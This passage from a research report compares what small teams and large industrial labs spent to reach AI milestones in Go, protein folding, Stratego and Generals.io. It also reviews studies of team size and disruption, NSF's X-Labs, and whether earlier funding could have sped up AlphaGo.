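| | AlphaZero | ELF OpenGo | Leela Zero | KataGo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Builder | DeepMind | Facebook | volunteers | David Wu |
| Chips | 5,000 TPUs | 2,000 GPUs | donated GPUs | about 27 GPUs |
| Training time | several days | 13 to 14 days | several years | 19 days |
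| Total computing | 41 TPU-years | 74 GPU-years | roughly 10 times KataGo's | 1.4 GPU-years |

Knowing DeepMind's method did not by itself make training cheap. Facebook used more chip-years to train ELF OpenGo than DeepMind had, although TPUs and GPUs differ too much for an exact comparison. ELF OpenGo's training would have cost about $320,000 to $970,000 and KataGo's about $6,200 to $18,500, at the $0.50 to $1.50 per GPU-hour assumed for OpenAI Five. KataGo was still the stronger program, winning 60 to 64 percent of its games in three 400-game matches against ELF OpenGo.

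The comparison with Leela Zero is rougher. Wu had to estimate how much computation it used because some of its training data was no longer online, and software faults had slowed the first 10 to 15 percent of its run. But Leela Zero's final network was twice as deep as KataGo's, and it had trained partly on games from ELF OpenGo's networks, which Wu left out of the estimate. Both the deeper network and the outside games make Leela Zero look more efficient than it was.

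### Where KataGo's savings came from

One of Wu's changes deals with a conflict in self-play. Each game gives the network many examples of good moves but only one result from which to learn to judge positions. The network therefore learns to judge positions fastest from many quick games, but learns to choose moves fastest when every turn gets a long search. At the start of training, KataGo's tree search ran for 600 steps on a quarter of its turns and 100 steps on the rest. The average was 225 steps, so KataGo could play about 2.7 times as many games as it could with 600 steps on every turn. It learned to choose moves only from the 600-step searches.

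Another change gave the network more to learn from each game. If a player loses because of one misjudged corner, the result alone doesn't show where the mistake was. KataGo also learned to predict who would own each point at the end of the game, so misjudging a corner produced a correction for that corner.

Wu measured the effect of each change by leaving it out of a two-day training run. The last column shows how many times longer training would take to reach the same strength without that change.

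| Change | How it works | Saving |
|---|---|---|
| Mixed search lengths | plays more games without losing good move examples | 1.37 |
| Forced exploration | makes the search try unlikely moves, then removes the bad ones from the training data | 1.25 |
| Whole-board summaries | gives each local part of the network information about the rest of the board | 1.60 |
| Predicting the reply | trains the network to guess the opponent's next move as well | 1.30 |
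| Predicting ownership and score | shows where a judgement went wrong | 1.65 |
| Go-specific inputs and shortcuts | tells the network about features such as groups that are certain to survive | 1.55 |

Together, the six savings multiply to a factor of about 9.1. The first four, which would work in many other games, account for a factor of 3.6, and the last two, which use knowledge of Go, account for 2.6. That leaves a factor of five or six of the total 50 unexplained. Wu suspects that several changes help more in long runs than in two-day tests, and that some of the gap with ELF OpenGo is due to engineering differences. He could not check this because repeating Facebook's run would have taken thousands of GPUs.

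KataGo also started with a small network, but the two-day tests did not measure the effect of this. Wu estimated that the computation needed to run a network grows in proportion to its depth times the square of its width. By this estimate, KataGo's first network needed about one twenty-fourth as much computation as its last, which it began using only after seven and a half days.

These savings depended partly on earlier work, so they don't mean that someone could have built AlphaGo Zero for $18,500 in 2017, when DeepMind's long run cost an estimated $4 million to $34 million. Wu already knew that learning from the rules alone worked, and he could test KataGo against published networks of known strength. He took the idea of predicting the opponent's reply from darkforest and the idea of predicting ownership from a 2018 paper on another Go program. His whole-board summaries resemble a technique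 from image recognition. KataGo is therefore good evidence that a result soon costs less than the first team spent on computing, but weak evidence about how much the first team could have saved.

Reaching ELF OpenGo's level also took much less compute than going far beyond it. According to Wang and colleagues, KataGo's newest networks in late 2022, the ones that lost to the ring attack, had been trained for more than 15,000 GPU-days. That was about 29 times as much as the original run and over half of what Facebook had used.

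### Rebuilding AlphaFold

David Baker's group at the University of Washington, which led the development of RoseTTAFold, had much less to copy from. DeepMind had described AlphaFold 2 in a 30-minute talk at the end of 2020 and given no date for releasing the program. Baker's group released RoseTTAFold in June 2021, a month before DeepMind published its code and paper. For that month, RoseTTAFold was the best structure prediction program that other scientists could use. It was less accurate than AlphaFold 2, but biologists could submit a sequence through a website without handling any code.

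RoseTTAFold's design differs from AlphaFold 2's. *Tools For Building Artificial Biological Nanostructures* describes a network with separate tracks for sequences, distances between residues and positions in space, and all three exchange information as the network runs. AlphaFold 2 instead refines its two tables first, then passes them to a separate part that builds the structure.

*Accurate prediction of protein structures and interactions using a 3-track neural network* has 32 authors from many institutions, almost as many as the 34 on DeepMind's paper. By that count the team was not small, though quite a few of them probably supplied test proteins rather than writing software. RoseTTAFold is better evidence of how much a short description helped than of what a small team can do. No academic group had come close to AlphaFold 2 at the 2020 contest, but within about six months of the talk,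 one had most of its accuracy.

Later academic replications had far more to work from. OpenFold reimplements AlphaFold 2, whose code was already public, and MIT's Boltz models (2024 and 2025) build on the published design of AlphaFold 3. These projects make the technology easier for others to train and change, but they can't show whether a university group would have found either design on its own.

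### Stratego: a first result for under $8,000

University researchers had already produced first results in poker with Libratus and Pluribus. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) notes that Libratus used unusually large bets that top players weren't making at the time. But no company had seriously attempted poker before them, whereas DeepMind had already made a serious attempt at Stratego.

Each Stratego player secretly arranges 40 pieces of different ranks and tries to capture the other's flag. Players can see where the opposing pieces are but learn what they are mostly by fighting them. A Texas hold'em player can have 1,326 different hands, while Stratego has more than 10^33 possible arrangements of pieces. The poker programs solve subgames by tracking every hand the opponent might hold, which isn't feasible with that many arrangements.

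Perolat, de Vylder and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, describe DeepMind's program, DeepNash, which played without any search. To keep self-play from going round in circles, as it can in StarCraft, DeepMind added a penalty for moving away from a reference strategy. Leaving out a matching term for the opponent, the reward for an action a becomes

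r − η ln(π(a) / π_ref(a)),

where r is the normal reward, π(a) is the probability the program now gives the action, π_ref(a) is the probability in the reference strategy, and η sets the strength of the penalty. DeepNash used an η of 0.2. If the reference strategy chooses an action half the time and the program starts choosing it 90 percent of the time, the reward for that action falls by 0.2 × ln(1.8), or about 0.12. The penalty damps the circling until the strategy settles. The settled strategy then becomes the new reference, and the process starts again. In theory, the sequence approaches a Nash equilibrium.

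DeepNash won 42 of 50 ranked games on the website Gravon in April 2022, which put it third in the site's all-time ranking. It beat the older Stratego programs in over 97 percent of games. Vincent de Boer, a former world champion who advised DeepMind on the project, expected DeepNash to do very well at a world championship.

Three years later, Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues introduced Ataraxos in *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (2025). They tested it against Pim Niemeijer, who has won four world championships and ranked first for more than 600 weeks.

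| | DeepNash | Ataraxos |
|---|---|---|
| Authors | 34, at or advising DeepMind | 6, at four American universities |
| Training hardware | 1,024 TPU nodes | 16 GPUs, then 4 |
| Training time | two to three months | one week, then four days |
| Estimated cost | $3.0 million to $4.5 million | under $8,000 |
| Self-play games | 5.5 billion | 163 million |
| Main test | 42 wins in 50 games on Gravon | 15 wins, 1 loss and 4 draws against Niemeijer |
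| Games at a world championship | 19 wins, 9 losses (2023) | 38 wins, 2 losses (2025) |

The match against Niemeijer is strong evidence that Ataraxos was the better player. If the two had been equally good, Ataraxos would have won at least 15 of the 16 decisive games in only about one of every 3,900 such matches. Niemeijer was paid $1,000 plus $100 for every win. He played over three weeks and knew that the program would not adapt to him, so he could have exploited any weakness repeatedly.

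DeepNash's record is harder to interpret. Sokota and colleagues point out that many players had left Gravon by 2022, when only 25 people appeared in its final yearly ranking, and that DeepNash's opponents didn't know they were facing a program. At the 2023 world championship, DeepNash lost to most of the highest-ranked players who tried it, including Niemeijer. These criticisms come from a competitor, but the championship result supports them. The two programs have never played each other, and DeepMind told Sokota and colleagues that DeepNash's code no longer worked.

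The cost given for DeepNash is also a competitor's estimate, and it relies on a DeepMind researcher's memory of how long training took. It works out to about $2 per TPU node per hour, slightly below the lowest price assumed for AlphaStar, so the estimate probably doesn't exaggerate the gap.

### What made Ataraxos so much cheaper

Ataraxos trained on about 34 times fewer games than DeepNash, and each game must have cost 11 to 17 times less. The lower cost per game reflects newer chips and a simulator that Sokota and colleagues wrote to run entirely on GPUs, designed to reach about 10 million board updates a second. The smaller number of games suggests better learning. Like DeepNash, Ataraxos is penalized for moving away from a reference strategy, but its training starts with a strong penalty and large changes to the network, then reduces both together. It also learns only from moves that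 turned out much better or worse than expected.

Ataraxos can also search during play, which DeepMind had considered impractical for Stratego. A second network predicts the opponent's hidden pieces from everything seen so far. The program draws possible arrangements from these predictions, plays each candidate move out for up to 40 turns, and shifts its choice toward the moves that did best. Search takes just over a second per move and adds about 120 Elo points, enough to win roughly two-thirds of games against the same program without search.

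The strict neglect explanation fits this case poorly. A company put dozens of people and millions of dollars into a little-studied game, but the easy gains took DeepNash only to expert level. Further progress required a better method, and once six academics had one, computing was a minor expense. The $8,000 excludes salaries and failed experiments, as such figures usually do, but Sokota and colleagues describe using "modest academic compute infrastructure", which makes large hidden costs unlikely.

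Ataraxos was the first program to reach its level of play, but the six drew on several years of work by people who had built the earlier programs, some of them in industry. DeepNash had shown that self-play with a penalty could produce an expert player. Marc Lanctot, who co-wrote the DeepNash paper, also co-wrote the 2023 paper behind Ataraxos's learning method with Noam Brown of Libratus and Pluribus. David Wu of KataGo helped to develop the search method.

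### Generals.io on four GPUs

Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026) report another first result at an even lower cost in *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*. Generals.io is an online strategy game in which two players expand across a grid, see only the area around their own territory, and try to capture the opponent's base. Their program trained for seven days on four GPUs. At the hourly price implied for Ataraxos, this training would cost about $1,750.

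The program ranked first in ten consecutive weekly standings and won 82.5 percent of its 1,147 rated games. It beat the player the community regards as the best ever by 189 games to 67. Its 32–18 record against the other top-rated player is less conclusive, since an equally strong player would do that well about 3 percent of the time.

The Generals.io program played only against its current self and learned only from wins and losses. It didn't use the human replays and league of opponents that AlphaStar needed, or the extra rewards for things like collecting gold that OpenAI Five needed. A fast new simulator made this approach practical. It runs 42.8 million turns a second on one GPU, compared with 8,800 for the previous simulator on a 64-thread processor. The team also borrowed an idea from Ataraxos, training only on the most informative moves, which doubled the number of training rounds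 the team could complete in a day.

However, Generals.io is far simpler than StarCraft II, and Straka and colleagues mention no earlier attempt by a company. The best previous learning program, written by two of the same three researchers, had reached only the top 25. Christiano would expect a few people to make a jump this large in a game with a few thousand players and hardly any researchers. The team was also experienced, since Lisý and Schmid had both worked on the poker program DeepStack.

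### EfficientZero and what should count as a surprise

EfficientZero, the Atari program that Yudkowsky mentioned in November 2021, shows how hard it can be to judge a small team's success. The benchmark gives a program two hours of experience with each of 26 games and scores it on a scale where random play is 0 and a human is 1. *Mastering Atari Games with Limited Data* (2021) reports a mean of 1.904 and a median of 1.160, with scores above the human's in 14 games. The older program DQN had a higher mean, 2.20, but a lower median, 0.959, after using 500 times as much data.

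Yudkowsky wanted to know how much more data the previous best method would have needed to catch up, which is hard to infer from a percentage gain in score. An outside estimate was that the most data-efficient version of DeepMind's MuZero would have needed about four times as much. Christiano thought the factor was probably higher. But he also guessed that the field had improved about fourfold in one recent year and twofold in the next, which would make another fourfold gain a good year rather than a break in the trend.

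He also thought the gain was easy to explain. MuZero planned with tree search, but it learned to predict the game mainly from rewards, which carry little information. The best method from a small academic group learned to predict much more about what would happen next, but it had no tree search. EfficientZero combined the two. Beth Barnes, another participant in the discussion, thought the added prediction was an obvious step that people had been discussing since about 2018, and wondered why DeepMind hadn't already taken it. Christiano answered that few people cared about learning Atari games in two hours.

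This is a reasonable account of EfficientZero, but it makes the Stratego result harder for Christiano to explain. He had thought a newcomer was unlikely to make large progress on Atari if DeepMind had tried about as hard and failed. On Stratego, DeepMind tried much harder than the newcomers, at least in people and computing, and they still overtook it by a wide margin. Christiano could fairly reply that the newcomers had three more years of published methods to draw on, and that nobody makes much money from Stratego. He said in 2021 that he would be truly surprised if a method like EfficientZero's turned out to be crucial for robotics, where much larger and better-funded teams were already working.

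## Why an integrated industrial team can work faster than university laboratories

A few academics overtook DeepMind at Stratego, but around a hundred teams finished far behind it in protein structure prediction in 2020. Mohammed AlQuraishi, who had competed against DeepMind in 2018, discussed the reasons in blog posts about the 2018 and 2020 contests, and called the second discussion "armchair sociology". He was an outside rival, so some of what he wrote about DeepMind's working habits is inference. But he knew the university side at first hand, and other cases provide some checks on his account.

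### Where the time goes

Academic protein-folding groups revealed much of their progress only every two years, when CASP announced its results. Until then, according to *AlphaFold @ CASP13*, they guarded their discoveries and kept reinventing one another's. If one laboratory found a better way to predict distances in early 2017 while another improved its folding software, each would learn of the other's method at the end of 2018. A program combining the two methods would first compete in 2020, about three years after the discoveries, whereas two people in the same office could combine them in weeks. Jinbo Xu and Yang Zhang were in roughly this position in 2018, because Xu published his distance method too late for other contestants to use it.

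The blind contest kept researchers from testing their programs on proteins whose structures they had already used in training. By 2018 AlQuraishi thought most people in the field could avoid that mistake without waiting for CASP. He had built ProteinNet, a public dataset with separate training and test proteins, so that groups could compare methods between contests. Sharing more often in this way takes little effort. Poker researchers had a contest every year, and the two groups that beat professionals in no-limit poker both built on work that Alberta had already published.

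Software engineers also save industrial teams time. AlQuraishi found that academic laboratories had almost no engineers on competitive salaries, so students often have to write the code that spreads training over many chips. He thought much of the first AlphaFold's success came from scaling up its training, which he considered mainly a software problem. Such work can be very useful outside companies too. The Generals.io program, for example, depended on a much faster simulator.

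Low turnover keeps knowledge in the team. *AlphaFold2 @ CASP14* contrasts DeepMind's professionals, who had worked at the same job for years, with university laboratories, which constantly lose students and postdoctoral researchers. If a newcomer needs a year to become fully useful, learning takes up a quarter of a four-year stay but only a tenth of a ten-year one. Researchers who leave also take with them unwritten knowledge of what failed. AlQuraishi didn't want universities to stop this turnover, because their main job is to train scientists. Alberta's poker group, which began in 1995 and helped to build DeepStack two decades later, suggests that a university can keep its expertise when a project lasts.

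Joint credit lets many people work on one system. The first author of a paper in these fields is usually the person who did most of the work, and young researchers need such papers to get their next job, so five students in one laboratory have good reason to build five separate programs. DeepMind named 18 joint first authors on its AlphaFold 2 abstract, which AlQuraishi saw as a sign of incentives that universities don't offer. People from many institutions built RoseTTAFold together within months, so his conclusion that academic groups could never coordinate as DeepMind did seems too strong.

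He also thought that DeepMind's researchers had few administrative duties, though he didn't estimate how many hours this saved. A scientist who spends two days of a five-day week on grant applications, committees and teaching needs five months to do three months of full-time research. But professors probably lose more time this way than the students and postdoctoral researchers who do most of the programming, so the effect on a whole laboratory may be smaller.

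### Computing power for failed attempts

Ample computing power lets a team try many designs. AlQuraishi thought DeepMind probably would not have found the simple folding method used in the first AlphaFold if it had been unable to test ideas so quickly.

AlphaFold 2's training time gives a rough idea of the difference this makes. One full run took about 11 days on 16 TPU boards. The table shows how many full runs a team could finish one after another in the two years between contests, and their cost at the prices used for AlphaStar.

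| TPU boards | Time per run | Full runs in two years | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 176 days | 4 | $42,000 to $140,000 |
| 16 | 11 days | 66 | $0.7 million to $2.2 million |
| 160 | 11 days, ten runs at once | about 660 | $7 million to $22 million |

A small group could narrow this gap by testing ideas in shorter runs, as David Wu did with KataGo, though a change may help more than a short run shows. Nobody outside DeepMind knows which row is closest to its real budget.

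University researchers can sometimes get a lot of computing for a single project, but the public supercomputer time that Libratus used was worth only about a quarter to a third of the estimated cost of running 16 boards for two years. The academic groups of 2018 had considerable computing power in total, as AlQuraishi pointed out, but it was spread over dozens of laboratories. If 50 of them had owned one board each, together they would have had three times as many as AlphaFold 2's training needed, yet each would have waited almost six months for one result. Part of the compute gap between universities and companies therefore comes from how universities divide what they have.

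### AlQuraishi's reservations

AlQuraishi still considered the individuals on the AlphaFold 2 team the most important factor. That explanation is hard to test because no second team had the same organisation and budget but different members.

He also thought the "fast and focused" model was good for answering questions but not for working out what to ask, which is the interesting part in most of biology. He agreed with the biologist Marc Kirschner that creative science is "more like a play group than a corporation". Protein structure prediction was an exception because it already had a clear goal, a way to score predictions, plenty of data and a contest.

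DeepMind deliberately chose such problems. AlQuraishi recalls Demis Hassabis saying that the company liked well-defined problems with clear objectives and metrics, which also describes Go, StarCraft and Stratego. Because the industrial projects in this report tackled problems that suit industrial teams, their results probably overstate how much faster such teams would be on an average scientific question. AlQuraishi expected that as DeepMind ran out of suitable problems in biology, it would divide its staff among smaller projects and become more like a group of well-funded academic laboratories.

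Speed also has drawbacks for other researchers. AlQuraishi argued that if DeepMind's work had taken ten years instead of four, several laboratories would have developed and published ideas along the way, including some that DeepMind never had. Some might have been useful for other problems. Instead, outsiders saw one polished method and little of what the team had tried. Scientists also find it harder to publish a different solution once a problem has been solved, which he blamed on academic incentives rather than on DeepMind. He still preferred having AlphaFold 2 to having the lost ideas. At least one alternative design, RoseTTAFold, did appear, but nobody knows how many other ideas researchers abandoned.

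### Large and small teams in citation data

A much larger body of evidence seemed at first to favour small teams. In 2019 Wu, Wang and Evans, in *Large teams develop and small teams disrupt science and technology*, analysed more than 65 million papers, patents and software products from 1954 to 2014. (This is Lingfei Wu, not the author of KataGo.) They wanted to know whether a work *disrupts* its field, by replacing what came before, or *develops* existing ideas. Their measure, the *disruption index*, is

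D = (F − B) / (F + B + R),

where F is the number of later papers that cite the work but none of its references, B is the number that cite both, and R is the number that cite only the references. If F is 60, B is 20 and R is 120, the index is 40/200, or 0.2. It ranges from −1 for a work that people always cite together with its sources to 1 for one that completely eclipses them.

*Large Teams Have Developed Science and Technology; Small Teams Have Disrupted It* (Wu, Wang and Evans, 2017), an earlier version of the study, found that solo authors were as likely as five-person teams to write a paper in the most-cited 5 percent, but 72 percent more likely to write one in the most disruptive 5 percent. Small teams tended to build on older and less popular work, and recognition came to them later. Nearly two-thirds of the effect remained when Wu and colleagues compared papers by the same scientist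 in teams of different sizes. The pattern was weakest in engineering and computing, the field closest to most of the cases here. It did not hold consistently there, and the data left out conferences where researchers in that field often publish.

Larger teams cite more references, and a longer reference list can lower a paper's index. Suppose the paper in the example had cited more sources. Ten of the 60 papers that cited it but none of its sources might now also cite one of the added sources, and another 100 papers might cite only the references. Then F is 50, B is 30 and R is 220, so the index falls from 0.2 to 0.07 although the paper's ideas are the same. Petersen and colleagues argued that growth in citations over the decades had produced the apparent advantage of small teams. When they controlled for that growth, larger teams looked slightly more disruptive.

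Lin, Li and Wu (2025), in *Team Size and Its Negative Impact on the Disruption Index*, replied that Petersen's group had counted only five years of citations, which was too short a period because small teams' work takes longer to catch on. They ran the same statistical model on papers from several years and found that the small-team advantage returned once they counted at least ten years of citations. Lingfei Wu was defending his own result.

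Leibel and Bornmann (2025), in *Introducing multiverse analysis to bibliometrics*, tried 320 combinations of the choices the two sides had made. Of these, 222 showed a statistically significant advantage for small teams and 38 showed one for large teams. They then kept the 60 combinations they considered equally defensible, all of which compared papers by the same author and allowed at least ten years for citations. Small teams were significantly more disruptive in 58 of them.

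The difference was tiny, however. Going from two authors to seven lowered the disruption score by about 5 percent of a standard deviation, while the gap between the median author and one at the 90th percentile for disruption was about 30 percent of a standard deviation. This fits AlQuraishi's view that the particular people matter most. But Leibel and Bornmann studied disruption rather than speed, and mostly looked at papers in natural science and medicine from 2000 to 2005.

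In *Large scientific teams are more, not less, disruptive*, Huang and Xie (October 2026) reached the opposite conclusion from the original study. They randomly deleted references from larger teams' papers until the lists were as short as solo authors'. Disruption then rose with team size, whether they counted citations for two years or for 30, which weakens the objection that Lin, Li and Wu had raised against Petersen. They also proposed a new index that compares a paper with each of its references separately and averages the results. Its mean rises from 0.19 for solo authors to 0.25 for teams of ten or more.

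Huang and Xie tested the new index on six lists of recognised breakthroughs, including Nobel Prize-winning work. The new index ranked a breakthrough above a randomly chosen ordinary paper 94 to 98 percent of the time, compared with 26 to 79 percent for the old index. But a paper's score on the new index also rises with its citation count. Suppose 1,000 papers cite a reference, and 5 percent of the papers that cite a newer work also cite that reference. If the newer work has 100 citations, it scores 0.08 against this reference. If it has 10,000, it scores 0.86. Prize-winning papers have many citations, so a measure of popularity would probably also do well on this test. Larger teams also get somewhat more citations on average, which could explain part of their higher scores.

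Huang and Xie do not claim that adding authors makes a paper more disruptive, since larger teams may choose different topics or have more resources. Taken together, the studies no longer support a large advantage for small teams, and they don't establish one for large teams either. They also count authors without recording how those authors worked, so they can't distinguish a paper by 30 people in one building from one by 30 people in ten competing laboratories, a difference central to AlQuraishi's explanation.

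### What money can buy

Some of the advantages he lists are for sale and others depend on rules and habits.

| Advantage | What money can do | What else has to change |
|---|---|---|
| Computing | buy or rent chips | someone has to concentrate them on one project |
| Software engineers | pay competitive salaries | universities need lasting jobs for people who don't publish much |
| Low turnover | fund longer contracts | the laboratory can't rely mainly on students |
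| Few administrative duties | hire support staff | funders have to ask for fewer applications and reports |
| Joint credit | very little | employers have to reward shared work |
| Frequent sharing | very little | groups have to stop competing with one another |

The Protein Structure Initiative was heavily funded but left the organisation of research largely unchanged. AlQuraishi says it helped to prepare the way for DeepMind, but complains that such efforts tend to be distributed. Distributing the work was reasonable for measuring structures, because ten centres can work on ten different proteins. It is much less suited to designing a single computer program, since every part affects the others.

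Grants may also change what small teams do. In the 2017 version of their paper, Wu and colleagues found that small teams funded by major government agencies were no more disruptive than large teams. This might be because reviewers are cautious, or because researchers feel bound to the plan they promised. The finding relies on the disputed index, so it is only tentative evidence.

James Evans, who wrote that study with two others, told UChicago News (*Bigger teams aren't always better in science and tech*) that funders should act like venture capitalists and support many small, largely disconnected efforts, most of which will fail. AlQuraishi wanted some concentrated projects modelled on DeepMind, perhaps in climate science. The two proposals suit different stages of research. When nobody knows which approach will work, separate teams explore more of them. Dividing researchers among separate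 teams slows them down once a field has a clear target and most of what it needs to reach it, as protein structure prediction did by 2018.

### Independent teams outside companies

A *focused research organisation* is meant to provide the benefits of a company team without a company. It employs scientists and engineers full time on one technical goal, usually a tool or technology that other researchers can build on. Quantum Zeitgeist's *$1.5B NSF X-Labs Fund Agile, High-Stakes Research for 10 Years* reports that think tanks and philanthropies have tested the model over the last six years. Its two examples are a brain-computer interface that uses ultrasound and a project to measure how much carbon dioxide the sea can be made to absorb. It gives no results for either that would allow a comparison with university groups.

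In August 2025 Caleb Watney of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, proposed that the US government fund 25 independent "X-Labs". According to the American Institute of Physics, each would receive $10 million to $50 million a year for seven years. The plan would therefore have cost $1.75 billion to $8.75 billion in total.

The US National Science Foundation (NSF) announced a similar scheme, called Tech Labs, on 12 December 2025. NSF officials said in The Scientist's *NSF Announces New Tech Labs Initiative, Researchers Respond* that they wanted to help teams turn early laboratory results into working technology, and to judge those teams more by prototypes than by publications. The Federation of American Scientists, in *Team Science needs Teamwork*, put the programme's scale at $10 million to $50 million a year and expected Tech Labs to be the first organisations of this type with mainly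 federal funding.

NSF had renamed the scheme X-Labs by May 2026, when it announced up to $1.5 billion in funding over ten years. The first two topics were scientific instruments and quantum systems. MeriTalk's *NSF Plans $1.5B Funding for ‘Breakthrough’ X-Labs Science Partnerships* explains that NSF will use flexible contracts and large multiyear awards, and that teams will compete for money tied to milestones. The full amount would average $150 million a year, enough for 15 laboratories at the bottom of Watney's range or three at the top.

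Even the bottom of that range would pay for a team like the one behind AlphaFold 2. At the $400,000 per person assumed for DeepMind, that team's 18 joint first authors would cost $7.2 million a year. That would leave $2.8 million for computing and everything else, enough to run more than 16 TPU boards all year. The schemes could also provide some of the advantages that money can't buy inside a university, because a team hired for one goal has less reason to divide its work into separate student projects. But researchers who hope to return to universities will still need first-author papers.

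Milestones may bring back some of the problems of ordinary grants. They work best when the funder can define success in advance, which is also when AlQuraishi expects a fast, focused team to do well. A team that finds halfway through that its plan is wrong, as DeepMind did with its first folding method, needs the freedom to change course. Inna Vishik, a physicist at the University of California, Davis, told The Scientist that NSF has traditionally given individual researchers this freedom. She welcomed the new scheme but hoped it wouldn't take money from basic research.

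It is too early to judge the results. NSF had planned to choose teams in the first half of 2026, according to AIP, but it invited the first proposals only in May. On 16 September NSF opened a third topic, AI for physical systems, and said it would invite proposals on two more later in the year, including "From Sequence to Function". If that topic includes proteins, it will be a harder test of the integrated-team model than AlphaFold was, because AlQuraishi thought biologists still had to decide what predicting a protein's function should mean.

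## Whether earlier investment would have brought the results sooner

Even a well-organised team can start too early. If a government had set up something like NSF's X-Labs in 2000 and given one of them the problem of Go or protein structure, the result might have come many years sooner. Or the government might have paid the team to wait for methods and data that other fields had yet to produce.

To make the question exact, suppose that the same people, with the same budget after inflation, had started five or ten years earlier and had known nothing about the method they would eventually use. If neglect was the only obstacle, the result also comes five or ten years earlier. If only readiness mattered, it comes no earlier at all. (The lead over trend answers a different question, because it compares DeepMind's result with a world in which DeepMind never entered the field.)

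A simple model shows why the answer can lie in between:

date of result = the later of (start + W) and (P + C).

W is the time the work takes if every ingredient is available, P is the date when the last ingredient that the team can't produce itself appears, and C is the time needed to combine that ingredient with the rest. Suppose W is three years, P is 2012, and C is one year. A team that starts in 2011 finishes in 2014. A team that starts in 2009 finishes in 2013, and starting five years earlier, in 2004, would not change that date. It is hard to determine which ingredients a team could have produced itself.

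### What AlphaGo needed

| Ingredient | Available by | Could a well-funded Go team have had it sooner? |
|---|---|---|
| Online records of strong players' games | 2005, perhaps earlier | yes, by collecting or buying game records |
| Monte Carlo tree search | 2006 | perhaps, since it needed an idea and an ordinary computer |
| Graphics chips that are easy to program for general computing | 2007 | no, the chip makers had much larger markets |
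| Deep networks that clearly beat older methods on images | 2012 | probably not |
| Deep networks that predict Go moves | late 2014 | yes, by up to two years |
| A value network | 2015 | yes, once it had the move-predicting network |

The date for game records comes from Smart Games, a website run by David Fotland, who wrote The Many Faces of Go. According to the site, monthly computer tournaments ran on the KGS server from March 2005, so people were playing there by then, though perhaps too few strong players to provide the games needed to train a network. AlphaGo Zero later learned without human games, but it needed much more computing.

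Tree search is harder to judge. According to the British Go Association, a French team was developing a closely related algorithm when Kocsis and Szepesvári published theirs, so by 2006 more than one group was capable of finding the idea. More researchers might have found it a few years sooner, but people had been writing Go programs for almost 40 years by then, and that history doesn't show how many more researchers it would have taken.

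The clearest sign of neglect is the gap between 2012, when image researchers showed what deep networks could do, and late 2014, when someone first published a strong move-predicting network for Go. Chips, game records and tree search were all available throughout. Go programmers also knew about neural networks. The British Go Association names WinHonte, from 2005, as apparently the first Go program to use one. A full-time team would probably have tried the new networks within months.

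### What the same computing would have cost

Older chips would have made all this more expensive. Epoch AI's *Trends in GPU price-performance* covers 470 graphics chips released between 2006 and 2021, and puts the time in which the computing speed per dollar doubled at about 2.5 years. The same computation t years earlier therefore cost

2^(t / 2.5)

times as much, which is 4 times as much for five years and 16 times for ten. The table applies these factors to the cost estimates for four projects.

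| Training | Estimated cost | Five years earlier | Ten years earlier |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero, three-day run (2017) | $0.7 million to $2.8 million | $2.8 million to $11 million | $11 million to $45 million |
| AlphaGo Zero, 40-day run (2017) | $4 million to $34 million | $16 million to $136 million | $64 million to $544 million |
| KataGo, first run (2019) | $6,200 to $18,500 | $25,000 to $74,000 | $99,000 to $296,000 |
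| AlphaFold 2, six runs (2020) | $61,000 to $203,000 | $244,000 to $812,000 | $1.0 million to $3.2 million |

The ten-year factor of 16 is uncertain. Epoch AI found a doubling time of 2.07 years for the chips that machine-learning researchers commonly used and 2.95 years for the best-value chip of each month, which would make the factor about 28 or 10. The doubling time of 1.7 years in Epoch AI's *Chip performance per dollar* applies to 2023 to 2025. The table also understates the cost for AlphaGo Zero and AlphaFold 2, because DeepMind trained both on TPUs, which did not exist in 2012. The 2007 figures for AlphaGo Zero are even less reliable, because CUDA, Nvidia's software for running general calculations on its graphics chips, came out only that year.

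A team with the same budget some years earlier would have had a quarter or a sixteenth of the computing. DeepMind's own tests suggest how that would have affected AlphaGo's play. AlphaGo was rated 3,168 on 280 GPUs and 2,937 on 64, a little under a quarter as many. The loss of 231 points is slightly more than one year of progress at Christiano's rate of 200 points a year. A sixteenth would be about 17 GPUs, and even with 8 the rating was 2,890. Twenty years of hardware progress is a factor of 256, which would leave about one GPU and a rating near 2,181, no better than a good amateur program.

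Brundage thought in 2016 that the same algorithms would probably not have produced a superhuman Go program 10 or 20 years earlier, and that "perhaps it was only around now" that the project made sense. DeepMind's tests support him on 20 years but are less clear about 10, because they show only how a finished program would have played on slower machines. AlphaGo's networks had already learned from millions of positions on 2015 hardware, while a team in 2005 would also have had to train them on the hardware of its time. Besides hardware, Brundage mentioned better neural networks and tree search.

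He also concluded from the same figures that if DeepMind had waited 10 or 20 years, more powerful hardware might have taken the same program from amateur to superhuman strength in one leap. On this reasoning, earlier investment would have made the rise in playing strength more gradual as well as earlier, because the first versions would have had to run on weaker machines.

### The Ing Prize

The Ing Foundation's million-dollar prize was the largest of 14 that Smart Games lists for beating human players. It offered NT$40 million, about $1.6 million, for beating a top professional without a handicap. The smallest offered NT$100,000 for winning with 16 extra moves at the start. The program Goliath won the smallest prize in 1991, and Handtalk won the next three, with 14 and 12 extra moves in 1995 and 10 in 1997. The 10 extra moves probably correspond to the 11-stone handicap in the British Go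 Association's account. Together the four prizes paid NT$700,000, less than 1 percent of the total on offer.

The programs thus needed six fewer extra moves after six years, which matches the one stone a year that Christiano found for 1980 to 2015. This record doesn't show that the prize sped up progress. The top prize was available only through 2000. That year's winning program, Wulu, lost all three handicap games against local youngsters.

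For some people, Go programming was more than a hobby by then. computer-go.info's *2000 Ing Computer Goe World Championships* indicates that six of the 14 entries, including the top three, had full-time programmers. Some programs also sold well, including Allan Scarff's version for a Nintendo console, which reached 140,000 copies. But Smart Games credits almost every program to a single person, so the field had no full-time team.

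The prize was also too small to attract such a team. A team of 15 that gave itself a 10 percent chance of winning $1.6 million could have expected about $11,000 each for several years of work. The prize games may also have made the programs look stronger than they were. Martin Müller points out in *Two Representative Computer Go Games* that the program he beat in 1998, despite giving it a 29-stone handicap, won the Ing Cup a few months later.

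### Japan's Fifth Generation Go program

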